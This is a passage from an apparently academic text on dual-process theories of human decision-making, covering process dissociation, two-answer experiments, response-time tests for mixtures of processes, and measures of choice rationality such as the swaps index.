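The equations also assume that deliberation prevails whenever it produces an answer. In some tasks the automatic process seems to prevail instead. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink, but they often cannot help reading the word. Stephen Lindsay and Jacoby therefore proposed a version in 1994 in which control matters only when the automatic process does not determine the response:

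P(right answer, aligned version) = A + (1 − A)C

P(right answer, conflict version) = (1 − A)C

The equation for aligned problems is the same as before, since both expressions equal A + C − AC, but the equation for conflict problems differs. In the earlier example, people are right on 90% of aligned problems and 70% of conflict problems, so A = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and C = 0.70/0.80 = 0.875.

| | Deliberation takes precedence | Intuition takes precedence |
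|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Share of answers that deliberation settles | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Both versions fit the two percentages perfectly, because each has two unknowns, but C means something different in each. When intuition takes precedence, C is the chance that deliberation succeeds given that intuition has not determined the answer. The deliberation weight is then (1 − A)C, or 0.70, rather than C itself, which is 0.875. Precedence here refers to which process determines the answer when the two conflict, not which comes first. In the default-interventionist account, for example, intuition comes first but deliberation can override it.

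Ferreira and colleagues reanalysed their experiments with intuition taking precedence and got a less sensible pattern. The memory load no longer affected either estimate, and practice on intuitive problems raised both. The original version also fitted the data from all four experiments adequately, while the alternative failed on one. This supports the original version, but it is somewhat circular to choose the equations that make the estimates respond as expected and then treat those responses as evidence that the labels are correct. Payne also points out that process dissociation does not guarantee that C is controlled or A automatic, and that researchers have to establish this by experiment.

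The number of answer options is another reason to prefer the original version. If neither process produces an answer, the alternative version counts the response as wrong on both kinds of problem. That makes sense for naming ink colours, where there are many possible mistakes. But with two options, someone guessing would be right about half the time.

### Asking for two answers

Process dissociation infers deliberation from the pattern of answers. A more direct approach is to record people's answers before they have had time to deliberate. In 2011, Thompson, Turner and Pennycook asked people for the first answer that came to mind, then showed them the problem again and let them think for as long as they liked. People spent little time on the second answer and rarely changed the first. The researchers also linked rethinking to a weak feeling that the first answer was right.

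In the usual default-interventionist account, people who solve a conflict problem start with the intuitive error and then correct it. If people rarely change their answers, most of those who end up right must have been right from the start. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) pointed out that Thompson's participants might have deliberated before giving their first answer, since only the instructions kept them from doing so.

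They therefore ran four online experiments with 419 people. In the first, people were only told to answer quickly. In the second, they had three seconds, about as long as a separate group had needed just to read the problem and click on an answer. In the third, they had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving the first answer. The fourth combined the time limit with the dots. Everyone answered eight base-rate problems similar to the lawyer–engineer one, and eight syllogisms, in which they judged whether a conclusion follows from two statements. Half of the problems of each type involved a conflict. For example, "roses are flowers" does not follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water", but people are tempted to accept the conclusion because it is true.

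The table shows the results for the conflict problems, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

When the final answer was right, the first answer had already been right 74.8% of the time for base-rate problems and 87.6% for syllogisms. People were not guessing, since on the versions without a conflict both answers were right about 90% of the time for base-rate problems and 73% for syllogisms.

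Making deliberation harder did not make first answers less accurate. On the base-rate conflict problems, 30% of first answers were right with instructions alone and 36% with both the time limit and the dots. For syllogisms the figures were 39% and 52%. Selection may explain part of this, because Bago and De Neys discarded answers that came too late or with a wrong dot pattern, about 17% of the total in the fourth experiment. People who found a problem hard were probably more likely to miss the limit.

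Later studies found the same thing with other problems. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, the vast majority of analytical final answers were ones that people had already given at the start. De Neys reports similar results for moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money, where there may be no right answer. People who ended up with the supposedly deliberate choice had typically made it immediately.

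De Neys acknowledges that we can never be certain a fast answer involved no deliberation, but he notes that tighter time limits and heavier cognitive loads typically left the results unchanged. A time limit works only if people keep to it, however. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compliance with a five-second limit for first answers averaged just 23.6%. Bago and De Neys's participants missed their time limit on only 12% of problems in the second experiment and 6% in the fourth, and the researchers excluded those answers.

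### Right answers without deliberation

The two-answer method gives its own estimate of α, the share of intuition's mistakes that deliberation corrects. On the base-rate problems, people's first answer was wrong in 66.8% of cases and they corrected it in 10.1% of all cases, so α is about 0.15. For syllogisms it is about 0.11. People also changed about 10% of their right first answers to wrong ones on the base-rate problems and about 8% on the syllogisms, which the DST model does not allow because it assumes deliberation never errs.

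Process dissociation gives higher figures for the same experiments. Using the final answers, C is about 0.34 for base-rate problems and 0.25 for syllogisms. Using only the first answers from the fourth experiment, which people gave under a time limit while remembering a pattern of dots, C is still 0.26 for both types of problem. If the constraints worked, most of this cannot be deliberation. C includes every answer that follows the rule, whether or not the tempting answer agrees with it, and some people can evidently apply the rule in three seconds while remembering the dots.

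Deliberation still seems to improve accuracy. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which time limits and similar constraints lowered accuracy on a wide range of bias problems from 62% to 52%. If the constraints removed all deliberation, intuition alone is right 52% of the time and deliberation corrects about a fifth of intuition's mistakes. If they removed only part of it, α is higher than a fifth.

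Right answers are therefore a poor measure of deliberation, and the findings undermine the common practice of using people's scores on such problems to measure how much they deliberate. De Neys criticises the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that intuition cannot produce one kind of answer. The DST model does not make this assumption, since its intuitive process sometimes picks the best option.

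First and final answers also bear on whether the weight is a share of people or a share of occasions. On average, participants showed the same pattern of first and final answers on 85% of their base-rate conflict problems and 74% of their syllogisms. About 60% showed the same pattern on every base-rate conflict problem. The one third of first answers that were right therefore came largely from people who were usually right, not from everyone being right a third of the time. A single Luce weight for the right answer, applied to the whole group, would misdescribe most of its members.

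Correct intuitions may also help to explain how people know when to deliberate. If only deliberation can find the right answer, then noticing that the intuitive answer is wrong already requires deliberation. De Neys argues that the standard accounts do not avoid this circularity. In one proposal, a third process compares the answers of the other two, but deliberation would still have to produce its answer first. The parallel-competitive account avoids the problem by assuming that deliberation runs all the time, which wastes effort whenever intuition is right.

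The circularity disappears if intuition can suggest both answers. Bago and De Neys propose that several intuitions of different strengths compete, including a logical one. When two of them are about equally strong, the person feels unsure, and that doubt can prompt deliberation. Their results fit this idea, since people were less confident in first answers they later changed and spent longer on the second answer in those cases.

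Luce weights come close to describing competing intuitions of different strengths. But if near-ties between these intuitions trigger deliberation, α should vary across menus, and be larger where the Luce weights are similar than where one option dominates. Confidence may not signal a switch between two distinct processes either, since Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, found that a model with the same settings for both answers fitted about 70% of people best.

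## Testing for two processes with response times

Choice probabilities cannot show whether one process or two produced them. For instance, a person with one system and fluctuating tastes could make the same choices as the canteen regular. But if intuition is faster than deliberation, mixing the two should also affect how long choices take.

### Where the curves cross

Let g₁(t) be the density of response times when intuition decides and g₂(t) the density when deliberation decides. A density is an idealised histogram, so its height at t shows how common times close to t are. With deliberation weight α, the density of all response times is

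f(t) = (1 − α) g₁(t) + α g₂(t)

Suppose an experimenter runs several conditions that differ only in α. For two conditions with weights α and α′, the gap between the curves is

f(t) − f′(t) = (α − α′) [g₂(t) − g₁(t)]

If two conditions have different weights, their response-time densities are equal exactly where g₁(t) = g₂(t). The densities for every such pair therefore cross at the same point. Jean-Claude Falmagne described this fixed-point property in 1968.

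*Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* (van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton, 2016) illustrates the property with a fast strategy that averages 500 milliseconds (standard deviation 100) and a slow one that averages 700 (standard deviation 200). If both densities are normal, they cross at 624 milliseconds and also at 243, where responses are rare. The table shows the percentage of responses that fall within a 10-millisecond window around each of three times.

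| Weight on the slow strategy | Average time | Around 500 ms | Around 624 ms | Around 800 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 540 ms | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 600 ms | 2.6% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 660 ms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

If a single process slowed down, the crossing points would move. For example, three normal curves with equal spreads and the averages in the table cross at 570, 600 and 630 milliseconds, halfway between each pair of averages. The test needs at least three conditions, because two curves will almost always cross somewhere. Researchers smooth each participant's response times into curves, find where each pair of curves crosses, and check whether the crossing points differ systematically between pairs.

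The test requires no theory of how either process works, but it does not measure α. The curves for weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 could equally come from weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on two other processes, one producing the 0.2 curve by itself and the other the 0.8 curve. A fixed point shows that the weight changed between conditions, but not what the weight was in any of them.

### When the test fails

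If the conditions don't affect response times, the curves coincide and have no separate crossing points, so the test can find a fixed point where there is none. Van Maanen and colleagues recommend first checking that response times differ between all three conditions.

The test can also miss a real mixture if the two processes have very different speeds. With strategies that average 400 and 1,000 milliseconds, the mixture has two peaks with few responses in between, and random variation there can hide the common crossing point that the test relies on. Heavy smoothing restores the crossing but removes the two peaks, which are themselves good evidence of a mixture.

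A bigger problem for two-system models is that the conditions must differ only in α. A deadline may make people guess more often, but it may also make them hurry their careful choices, which changes g₂. The same problem arises if the chance of deliberating depends on how long deliberation would take, for example if people fall back on intuition when a question is hard. Van Maanen and colleagues simulated 50 people giving 200 responses per condition, and the test supported a mixture only when this dependence was close to zero. If doubt about a first answer prompts deliberation, as many psychologists believe, the weight will depend on the question's difficulty in a similar way, so people could have two processes and still fail the test.

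Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020), in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options in repeated economic choices*, applied the test to choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one with more money at stake. They asked 37 people to choose between possible gains and 36 between possible losses. Before each choice, a cue told people to be thoughtful, fast or both. Under time pressure, people chose the safer lottery more often with gains and the riskier one more often with losses. As the session went on, they also increasingly chose the type they had been choosing most.

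Intuition could explain both changes, but the response times supported a mixture only for the drift over the session. The data were three times as likely if the curves for the beginning, middle and end of the session crossed at one point as if they crossed at several. For time pressure, the data were about eight times as likely with several crossing points as with one. Couto and colleagues suggest that time pressure distorts a single process, while a separate habit of repeating past choices takes over more often as the session goes on.

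Neither result is strong. Time pressure probably speeds up each process as well as changing the weight, which would hide a fixed point. The result for the drift depends on how accurate the test is. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023) checked this in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, using response times from 44 people who calculated each lottery's expected value in some blocks and followed their own preferences in others. Calculating took them about 0.7 seconds longer.

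The researchers combined the two kinds of trial into artificial conditions. In some sets of conditions, the proportions differed between conditions, so the test should have found a fixed point. In the control sets, every condition was half calculation and half preference, and the conditions differed only in whether their trials came from the beginning, middle or end of the session. The test scored at most 64% at telling the two kinds of set apart, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. This makes the evidence for a habit process doubtful, because that evidence also came from comparing the beginning, middle and end of a session.

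Couto and colleagues also list studies that found a fixed point when people switch between two tasks, and others that found none when people trade accuracy for speed. In the second case, people seem to lower their standards on all trials. This is a little surprising, because one might expect people in a hurry to guess on some trials and think on the rest.

### Why fast choices need not be intuitive

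A more common approach is to compare how long people take to choose each option and treat the faster choices as intuitive. In 2012, for example, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak found that people who decided faster gave more to a common pool, and suggested that people cooperate intuitively. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) argue in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that a single process can produce such differences.

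In evidence-accumulation models, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. The best-known version is the drift-diffusion model. Evidence starts at zero, drifts towards the better option at an average rate μ, and fluctuates randomly along the way. The person chooses the better option if the evidence reaches θ and the worse one if it reaches −θ. If the random fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second, then

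P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μθ))

average time = (θ/μ) × tanh(μθ)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The table shows some values for θ = 1.

| Drift μ | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |

The drift is larger when one option is much better than the other, so easy choices are fast. For any single question, the model predicts the same average time whichever option the person picks, so the averages for the two options can differ only when a researcher pools several questions. Suppose the selfish option is much more attractive to the participants in half the questions (μ = 2), and the other half are toss-ups (μ = 0). Selfish choices then take 0.66 seconds on average and generous ones 0.98 seconds, because nearly all the generous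 choices come from the slower toss-ups.

Krajbich and colleagues found this pattern when 25 people made 70 choices about dividing money between themselves and someone else. They chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and selfish choices took 2.8 seconds, compared with 3.1 for generous ones. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each person preferred the chosen option.

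The choice of questions can make impatient choices faster than patient ones. In one experiment, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, and they took about as long to choose the immediate money as the delayed money. When the researchers kept only 140 of the 216 questions, to make the immediate money more attractive overall, choices of the immediate money were significantly faster. Faster impatient choices therefore don't show whether intuition is the impatient system, as Schneider's model assumes, or the patient one, as in Masatlioglu and Vu's estimates.

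Finally, they repeated the common-pool experiment with 175 people in Zurich. Each person decided how many of 40 units to contribute, and every unit contributed paid each of the four group members 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units.

| Paid to each member per unit | Average contribution, faster half | Average contribution, slower half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

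The faster half gave less when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap. At 0.5, the rate in the original study, the difference was not statistically significant. If cooperation were simply the fast, intuitive response, the faster half should have given more at every rate. These results show that a difference in speed between two options is not enough to establish that there are two processes. They don't show that there is only one, and Krajbich and colleagues note that their argument does not cover experiments that impose time pressure.

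Speed is also a poor guide to deliberation on puzzles designed to measure deliberation. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy among 391 people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2018), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, add that the faster of two groups may still be taking long enough to deliberate.

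### Fast errors and slow errors

Response times are more informative when a researcher knows beforehand which answer intuition favours, as in process dissociation. In Alós-Ferrer's 2018 dual-process diffusion model, each process has its own accumulator, with the same thresholds but different drifts. Deliberation drifts towards the right answer. Intuition drifts faster, towards the right answer on aligned problems and the wrong one on conflict problems. One of the two processes determines each answer, as in the mixture formula, but here deliberation can also make mistakes.

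For example, let α be 0.4 and θ be 1, with a drift of 1 for deliberation and 2 for intuition. For comparison, the table includes a person with one accumulator whose drift is the weighted average of these two, 1.6 on aligned problems and −0.8 on conflict problems.

| Model | Problem | Right answers | Average time when right | Average time when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accumulators | Aligned | 94% | 0.59 s | 0.71 s |
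| Two accumulators | Conflict | 36% | 0.75 s | 0.50 s |
| One blended accumulator | Aligned | 96% | 0.58 s | 0.58 s |
| One blended accumulator | Conflict | 17% | 0.83 s | 0.83 s |

In both models, correct answers are less common and slower on conflict problems, so neither pattern is evidence for two processes. The speed of errors is more informative. With two accumulators, most errors on conflict problems come from intuition and are fast. On aligned problems, intuition is nearly always right, so most errors come from deliberation and are slow.

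Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024), in *Errors, Fast and Slow*, show that these predictions hold for any two processes, not just diffusions, provided that intuition is faster and picks its favoured answer more reliably than deliberation picks its own. They tested the predictions on 31 experiments that other researchers had run for other purposes, with tasks ranging from naming ink colours to recognising words and judging syllogisms. At the 5% level, errors were significantly slower than right answers on aligned problems in 26 experiments and significantly faster on conflict problems in 23. Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer (2013), in *Fast or Rational?*, had already confirmed the predictions in an experiment where repeating a choice that had just paid off could conflict with updating beliefs correctly.

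The slow errors are a problem for the DST model, in which deliberation never errs and all mistakes come from intuition. If intuition is faster, errors should be fast on aligned problems too. The model could still fit if intuition takes longer when it picks an option it rarely favours. Otherwise, deliberation must also be noisy, as it is when a second Luce rule replaces the fixed ranking. Most of the 31 experiments concerned perception, attention or memory, so errors may not be slow in choices such as what to eat for lunch.

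A simple mixture also fits some of the data poorly. In such a model, right answers should be slower on problems with no tempting answer, where they all come from deliberation, than on conflict problems, where a few come from intuition. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani found the reverse more often, with right answers significantly slower on conflict problems in nine comparisons and faster in one. They suggest that detecting and resolving a conflict takes extra time. If so, the processes affect each other, and comparing conflict and aligned problems would not reveal a fixed point even if there were two processes.

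A single accumulator can also produce fast or slow errors if its drift or starting point varies from trial to trial. Researchers usually choose these settings after seeing the data, whereas the two-process model predicts in advance which errors will be fast. This is an advantage, but it doesn't rule out a single accumulator that uses two kinds of evidence. Many of the tasks supply both kinds, as when the word "blue" is printed in red ink and the word and the ink suggest different answers.

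### One process after another, or both at once

In the default-interventionist account, intuition comes first and deliberation may take over. Adele Diederich and Jennifer Trueblood turned this idea into a diffusion model in 2018. Evidence drifts at System 1's rate until a certain moment, then at System 2's rate. System 2 starts from the evidence accumulated under System 1, so intuition still influences choices after deliberation has begun.

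One example is a choice between a sure amount and a gamble worth the same on average, presented either as a gain or as a loss. System 1 favours the sure amount when the choice looks like a gain and the gamble when it looks like a loss. System 2 is unaffected by the presentation. If someone dislikes risk on reflection, System 2 favours the sure amount, so the systems agree about gains and conflict about losses. When they conflict, early choices tend to favour the gamble and later ones the sure amount, so gambling is faster on average. When they agree, the gamble is the less popular choice. It is slower on average if System 1 has the stronger drift, because people then choose it mostly late, and faster if System 2 does.

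This model has no fixed α. The nearest equivalent is the share of choices still open when System 2 takes over, which depends on how strongly intuition favours one option. If the switch comes after half a second and the threshold θ is 1, 69% of choices are still open when System 1 is indifferent, but only 36% are when its drift is 2. Deadlines also lower the share, because people with less time settle for a lower threshold. With System 1 indifferent, lowering θ from 1 to 0.7 also reduces the share from 69% to 36%. A researcher who assumed a constant weight would misread both changes.

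Diederich (2023), *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices*, describes the alternative, a parallel architecture in which both systems operate from the start and influence each other. In the simplest case, the two drifts add up throughout the choice, which gives the blended accumulator from the table above. Conflict then slows all choices instead of speeding up choices of one option. Diederich objects that most formal dual-process models ignore timing, and that averaging the two systems' values makes it questionable whether there are two systems at all.

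### The case for one process

Race models give each answer its own accumulator of evidence, and the first accumulator to reach a threshold determines the choice. Purcell and colleagues used one accumulator for the logical answer and another for the tempting one, and compared people's quick first answers with their unhurried second ones. In the default model, both answers followed the same rules. Other versions let the strength of inhibition or the rate of gathering evidence change between the first and second answers, sometimes depending on how confident the person was in the first.

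The default model fitted most people best. For a minority, the best-fitting model was one in which the threshold for the second answer depended on confidence in the first. In this model, deliberation changes how much evidence a person demands, not the way they think. The results are preliminary, and Purcell and colleagues were still checking whether their method could recover the correct parameters from simulated data.

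Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether people reason differently when they try to deliberate. Each of the 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, based on predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. The researchers told one group to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other to take their time and decide consciously.

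The researchers compared four models of how people combine the predictions. Three were step-by-step rules: following the most accurate expert who favours one stock over the other, counting the favourable predictions, or adding them up weighted by accuracy. The fourth was a constraint-satisfaction network, in which experts and stocks are connected nodes. Activation passes back and forth between them until the network settles on one stock and the evidence that supports it. The number of rounds this takes predicts response time, and the final difference in activation between the stocks predicts confidence.

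The deliberate group took much longer, felt they were deciding more consciously, and chose the better stock more often. But they were no more likely to use step-by-step rules, and the network was the best model for most people in both groups. It also predicted response times and confidence better for the deliberate group. Forst and Glöckner also cite an eye-tracking study in which the main effect of asking people to deliberate was that they double-checked the information more.

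This is good evidence that people can deliberate without switching to step-by-step rules. It is weaker evidence against a mixture of processes, because the researchers assigned each participant one strategy for the whole experiment instead of letting them alternate. The task also had no obvious tempting answer for deliberation to override, and participants told to be intuitive had no deadline, so they could still deliberate.

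Hochman (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, reaches a similar conclusion about step-by-step rules but keeps two systems. Hochman argues that intuition and deliberation can each rely on a single feature or weigh all features against each other, though theorists often assume that intuition does the first and deliberation the second. Even if two processes exist, a two-system model could still be wrong to assume that one follows a fixed ranking or that the other follows the Luce rule.

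### Critics and defenders

Other critics doubt that the distinction makes sense. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that the features that supposedly define each type of thinking, such as speed, effort, awareness and intention, don't reliably occur together. An experienced typist, for example, types quickly and with little effort, but on purpose. If they are right, dividing thinking into two types leaves out most of the possible combinations of these features.

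Evans and Stanovich had already answered an earlier form of this objection with their narrower definition, based on working memory. They treated speed and most other features as typical of each type of thinking but not part of its definition. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) use the same kind of definition in a commentary on the criticism of response times.

This reply answers the objection that fast thinking is sometimes careful. But it also means that response times can test the distinction only indirectly, because a process could be quick or slow whether or not it uses working memory. A more direct test is to occupy working memory while people choose. In experiments that did this, a memory load reduced the estimate of deliberation on probability puzzles but had no detectable effect on the consistency of budget choices.

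### What α means if there is one process

If people have only one process, a fitted deliberation weight still measures something, but what it measures depends on how the researcher estimates it. Suppose a person with a single accumulator chooses between two options, and a researcher fits the tremble model, in which intuition picks each option half the time. The tremble model gives the better option a probability of (1 + α)/2. Setting this equal to the diffusion formula gives

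α = tanh(μθ)

With θ at 1, the estimate of α is 0.46 for a drift of 0.5, 0.76 for a drift of 1 and 0.96 for a drift of 2. The estimate also rises with the threshold. For a more careful person with θ at 1.5, the estimate for a drift of 1 is 0.91 instead of 0.76, and the average time is 1.36 seconds instead of 0.76. So α combines how easy the question is with how much evidence the person demands. It could still help compare the same person's care on the same questions under different conditions, but it would not be the share of choices that a second process makes.

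Masatlioglu and Vu's recovery method can give a very different weight for the same person. If drift is proportional to the difference in value between the options, the diffusion formula for pairs is a softmax rule whose multiplier grows with the threshold, much as it grows with deliberation time in the model described earlier. If the person also follows that rule on menus of three, the choices obey IIA, and the recovery formula gives α = 0 however careful the person is. A weight of 0.76 from pairs and 0 from larger menus would suggest that the person has one noisy process.

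A clearly positive weight from the recovery method therefore rules out this simple kind of single process, but not all kinds. If tastes fluctuate within a single process, α would measure how much more often one ranking comes to mind than the Luce rule allows.

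## Whether the weight measures rationality

If the DST model fits a person's choices well with α at 0.4, the person takes the top option of one fixed ranking at least 40% of the time from every menu, whatever the Luce weights are. This holds even if a single process produces the choices. Economists traditionally call someone rational if they take that option every time, so Masatlioglu and Vu propose α as a measure of rationality. They call it conservative because intuition also sometimes picks the best option, and α doesn't count those choices.

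### Better choices on every menu

Their main argument is that more deliberation leads to better choices, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. One person's choices dominate another's if, for every menu and every option x on it, the first person is at least as likely to end up with x or something better. In the DST model, the probability of choosing one of the top few options on a menu is

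α + (1 − α) × (the share of the menu's Luce weight that those options hold)

Raising α can only increase this probability. So if two people have the same ranking and the same Luce weights, the first person's choices dominate the second's exactly when the first person's α is at least as high. For example, raising the canteen regular's α from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the probability of salad on the full menu from 52% to 68%, and that of salad or soup from 82% to 88%. The result does not depend on how much better salad is than soup.

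The condition about Luce weights matters because people with different experience are likely to have different intuitions. Suppose a newcomer to the canteen also ranks the dishes salad, soup, pasta, but has Luce weights of 16, 4 and 1 for them and deliberates on only 10% of days. The table shows how often the newcomer and the regular each take the best dish.

| Menu | Regular, α = 0.4 | Newcomer, α = 0.1 |
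|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | 52% | 78.6% |
| Soup, pasta | 77.5% | 82% |
| Soup, salad | 57.1% | 82% |
| Pasta, salad | 64% | 94.7% |

The newcomer's choices dominate the regular's, although the newcomer's α is a quarter as large. Masatlioglu and Vu show that a higher α guarantees better choices if the Luce weights also favour the preferred options at least as strongly. When the person with the higher α has Luce weights that favour those options less strongly, as the regular does here, α alone does not show who chooses better.

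### Counting the options passed over

Other measures of rationality assume no model, so they count good choices whether they come from deliberation or intuition. One is the swaps index, which Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester published in 2015. Take any ranking of the options, and let the size of a mistake be the number of better options the person passed over. The average mistake under that ranking is

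I(ρ, ranking) = the sum, over every menu S and every option x in S, of σ(S) × ρ(x, S) × (the number of options in S ranked above x)

where σ(S) is the share of occasions on which the person faces menu S. The swaps index is the lowest value of I over all rankings, and the swaps preference is the ranking that gives it. A lower index means more rational choices, and 0 means that the person always follows one ranking.

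If the four canteen menus are equally common, the regular passes over an average of 0.42 better dishes per lunch under the ranking salad, soup, pasta, and no other ranking gives a lower figure. Someone with the same Luce weights who never deliberated would score 0.44, but under the ranking soup, pasta, salad, which fits intuitive choices best. Under the regular's ranking, that person would score 0.70.

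This difference disappears when the two systems are aligned, because the swaps preference is then always the deliberate ranking. The best option on a menu adds nothing to the index, and every other option has a probability of (1 − α)w(x)/w(S), so the index is 1 − α times its value under intuition alone. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, with aligned systems and a shared ranking, a higher α always means a lower index, provided the Luce weights favour the preferred options at least as strongly. This is true however often each menu comes up.

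### When the index and the weight disagree

If the systems are not aligned, the order can reverse. Masatlioglu and Vu compare two people who both rank x first, y second and z third. They share an intuition that favours the worst option, with Luce weights of 0.25 for x, 0.05 for y and 0.70 for z. One has an α of 0.60 and the other 0.55.

For both, the ranking with the smallest average mistake is x, z, y, which puts the worst option above the second-best. The table shows how much each menu adds to the average.

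| Menus | Share of occasions | α = 0.60 | α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | 45% | 0.1440 | 0.1620 |
| {y, z} | 45% | 0.2820 | 0.2610 |
| {x, y} and {x, z} | 5% each | 0.0181 | 0.0203 |
| Swaps index | | 0.4441 | 0.4433 |

The person who deliberates more gets the worse score, although their choices are better on every menu. The reversal comes from the menu {y, z}, where deliberation always picks y, which is a mistake under the ranking x, z, y. Under the true ranking the scores would be in the right order, at 0.4471 and 0.5030, but the index uses whichever ranking gives the lowest score.

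This example is weak as a practical warning. The two scores differ by less than 0.001, and a researcher would need nearly a million choices from each person before the gap was as large as one standard error. The example also depends on how often each menu appears. If all four were equally common, the scores would be 0.327 for the person with α at 0.60 and 0.337 for the other, which would rank the two people the same way α does.

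The same example gives a larger reversal if it includes people who deliberate half the time or less, whom Masatlioglu and Vu leave out. With the same Luce weights and four equally common menus, someone who never deliberates scores 0.21, while someone who deliberates 70% of the time scores 0.25. The person who never deliberates usually chooses z when it is available, and their choices fit the ranking z, x, y fairly well. The reversal rate has the same weakness, since a person who reliably follows a bad intuition looks consistent.

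Whether this is a fault in the index depends on the question. A score of 0.21 correctly indicates that some ranking fits these choices fairly well. It does not indicate whether the person would endorse that ranking on reflection, which cannot be inferred from choices without a model. The DST model can identify a deliberate ranking, even one whose best option the person rarely chooses, but only if its assumptions about the two processes are right.

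### Frequency and severity

In another of Masatlioglu and Vu's examples, the swaps preference is the true ranking for both people, and the index still reverses the order of α. The menus are as frequent as in the previous example. One person has an α of 0.95 and the same intuition as before, which favours z. The other has an α of 0.90 and an intuition that favours y, with Luce weights of 0.25 for x, 0.70 for y and 0.05 for z.

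| | α = 0.95 | α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the person misses the best option | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Better options passed over per miss | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| Swaps index | 0.056 | 0.044 |

The index is hard to fault here. The two people miss the best option almost equally often, but their mistakes differ in size. When all three options are available, the person with α at 0.95 chooses z, the worst option, 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the second person. If z were a dangerous medicine and x and y were good ones, most people would prefer that the second person choose for them.

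Stochastic dominance does not rank these two people either. The person with α at 0.95 is more likely to get x from the full menu (96.3% against 92.5%), but the person with α at 0.90 is more likely to avoid z. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer α to the index. It shows that the index depends on how severe the mistakes are, while α measures only how often deliberation determines the choice.

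### Consistency without a perfect score for certainty

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, criticise the swaps index for different reasons. Someone who likes two options equally might reasonably toss a coin. Whichever option is ranked higher, this person passes it over half the time, so their score is 1/2, the worst possible for a single pair. Only a person whose choices never vary can get a perfect score.

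The index also largely ignores cycles. Suppose one person follows the Luce rule with weights of 20, 19 and 18 for x, y and z. Another chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each 70% of the time. Averaged over the three pairs, the Luce chooser scores 0.48 and the circular chooser 0.43, so the circular chooser looks more rational.

Ok and Tserenjigmid measure something else, which is whether a person's choices from different menus fit together. They pick a threshold λ between 0 and 1 and call an option acceptable on a menu if the person chooses it at least λ times as often as the most popular option there. They then check whether these acceptable options could be the ones that some preference ranks highest. The preference has to be transitive, but it can leave some options uncompared. Such a preference exists if and only if three conditions hold:

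- An option that is acceptable on a menu is also acceptable on every smaller menu that includes it.
- An option that is acceptable in a pair with each of the others on a menu is also acceptable on that menu.
- If only x is acceptable from {x, y} and only y from {y, z}, then only x is acceptable from {x, z}.

There is no single right threshold, so their index is the share of all thresholds between 0 and 1 at which the conditions hold. A score of 1 is perfect, and the canteen regular scores 0.77. The conditions fail at a threshold of 0.6, for example, because soup is acceptable against pasta and against salad but not on the full menu, where the regular chooses it only 0.58 times as often as salad.

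This index gives a perfect score of 1 to every Luce chooser and to anyone who always follows one ranking. Each of the regular's two processes would therefore score 1 alone, but the mixture scores less because it violates IIA. The recovery method relies on these violations, so the index tends to penalise the pattern that reveals deliberation.

### Why more deliberation can lower the score

The tremble model, in which intuition picks every option with equal probability, is the simplest example of the effect. In a pair, the person chooses the worse option (1 − α)/(1 + α) times as often as the better one. On a menu of n options, the ratio of each worse option to the best falls to (1 − α)/(1 + (n − 1)α). At any threshold between the two ratios, a worse option is acceptable in every pair but not on the full menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid's index is 1 minus the gap between the ratios.

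| α | Index with 3 options | Index with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The index is U-shaped in α. Ok and Tserenjigmid defend this by pointing out that someone who chooses entirely at random may be indifferent between all the options, which is rational. When α is tiny, random choice is the person's main behaviour, and calling it a mistake makes little sense. This is sensible for choices whose origin is unknown. But a chooser in the tremble model does have a ranking and often fails to follow it, so if the model is true, the left half of the U is misleading.

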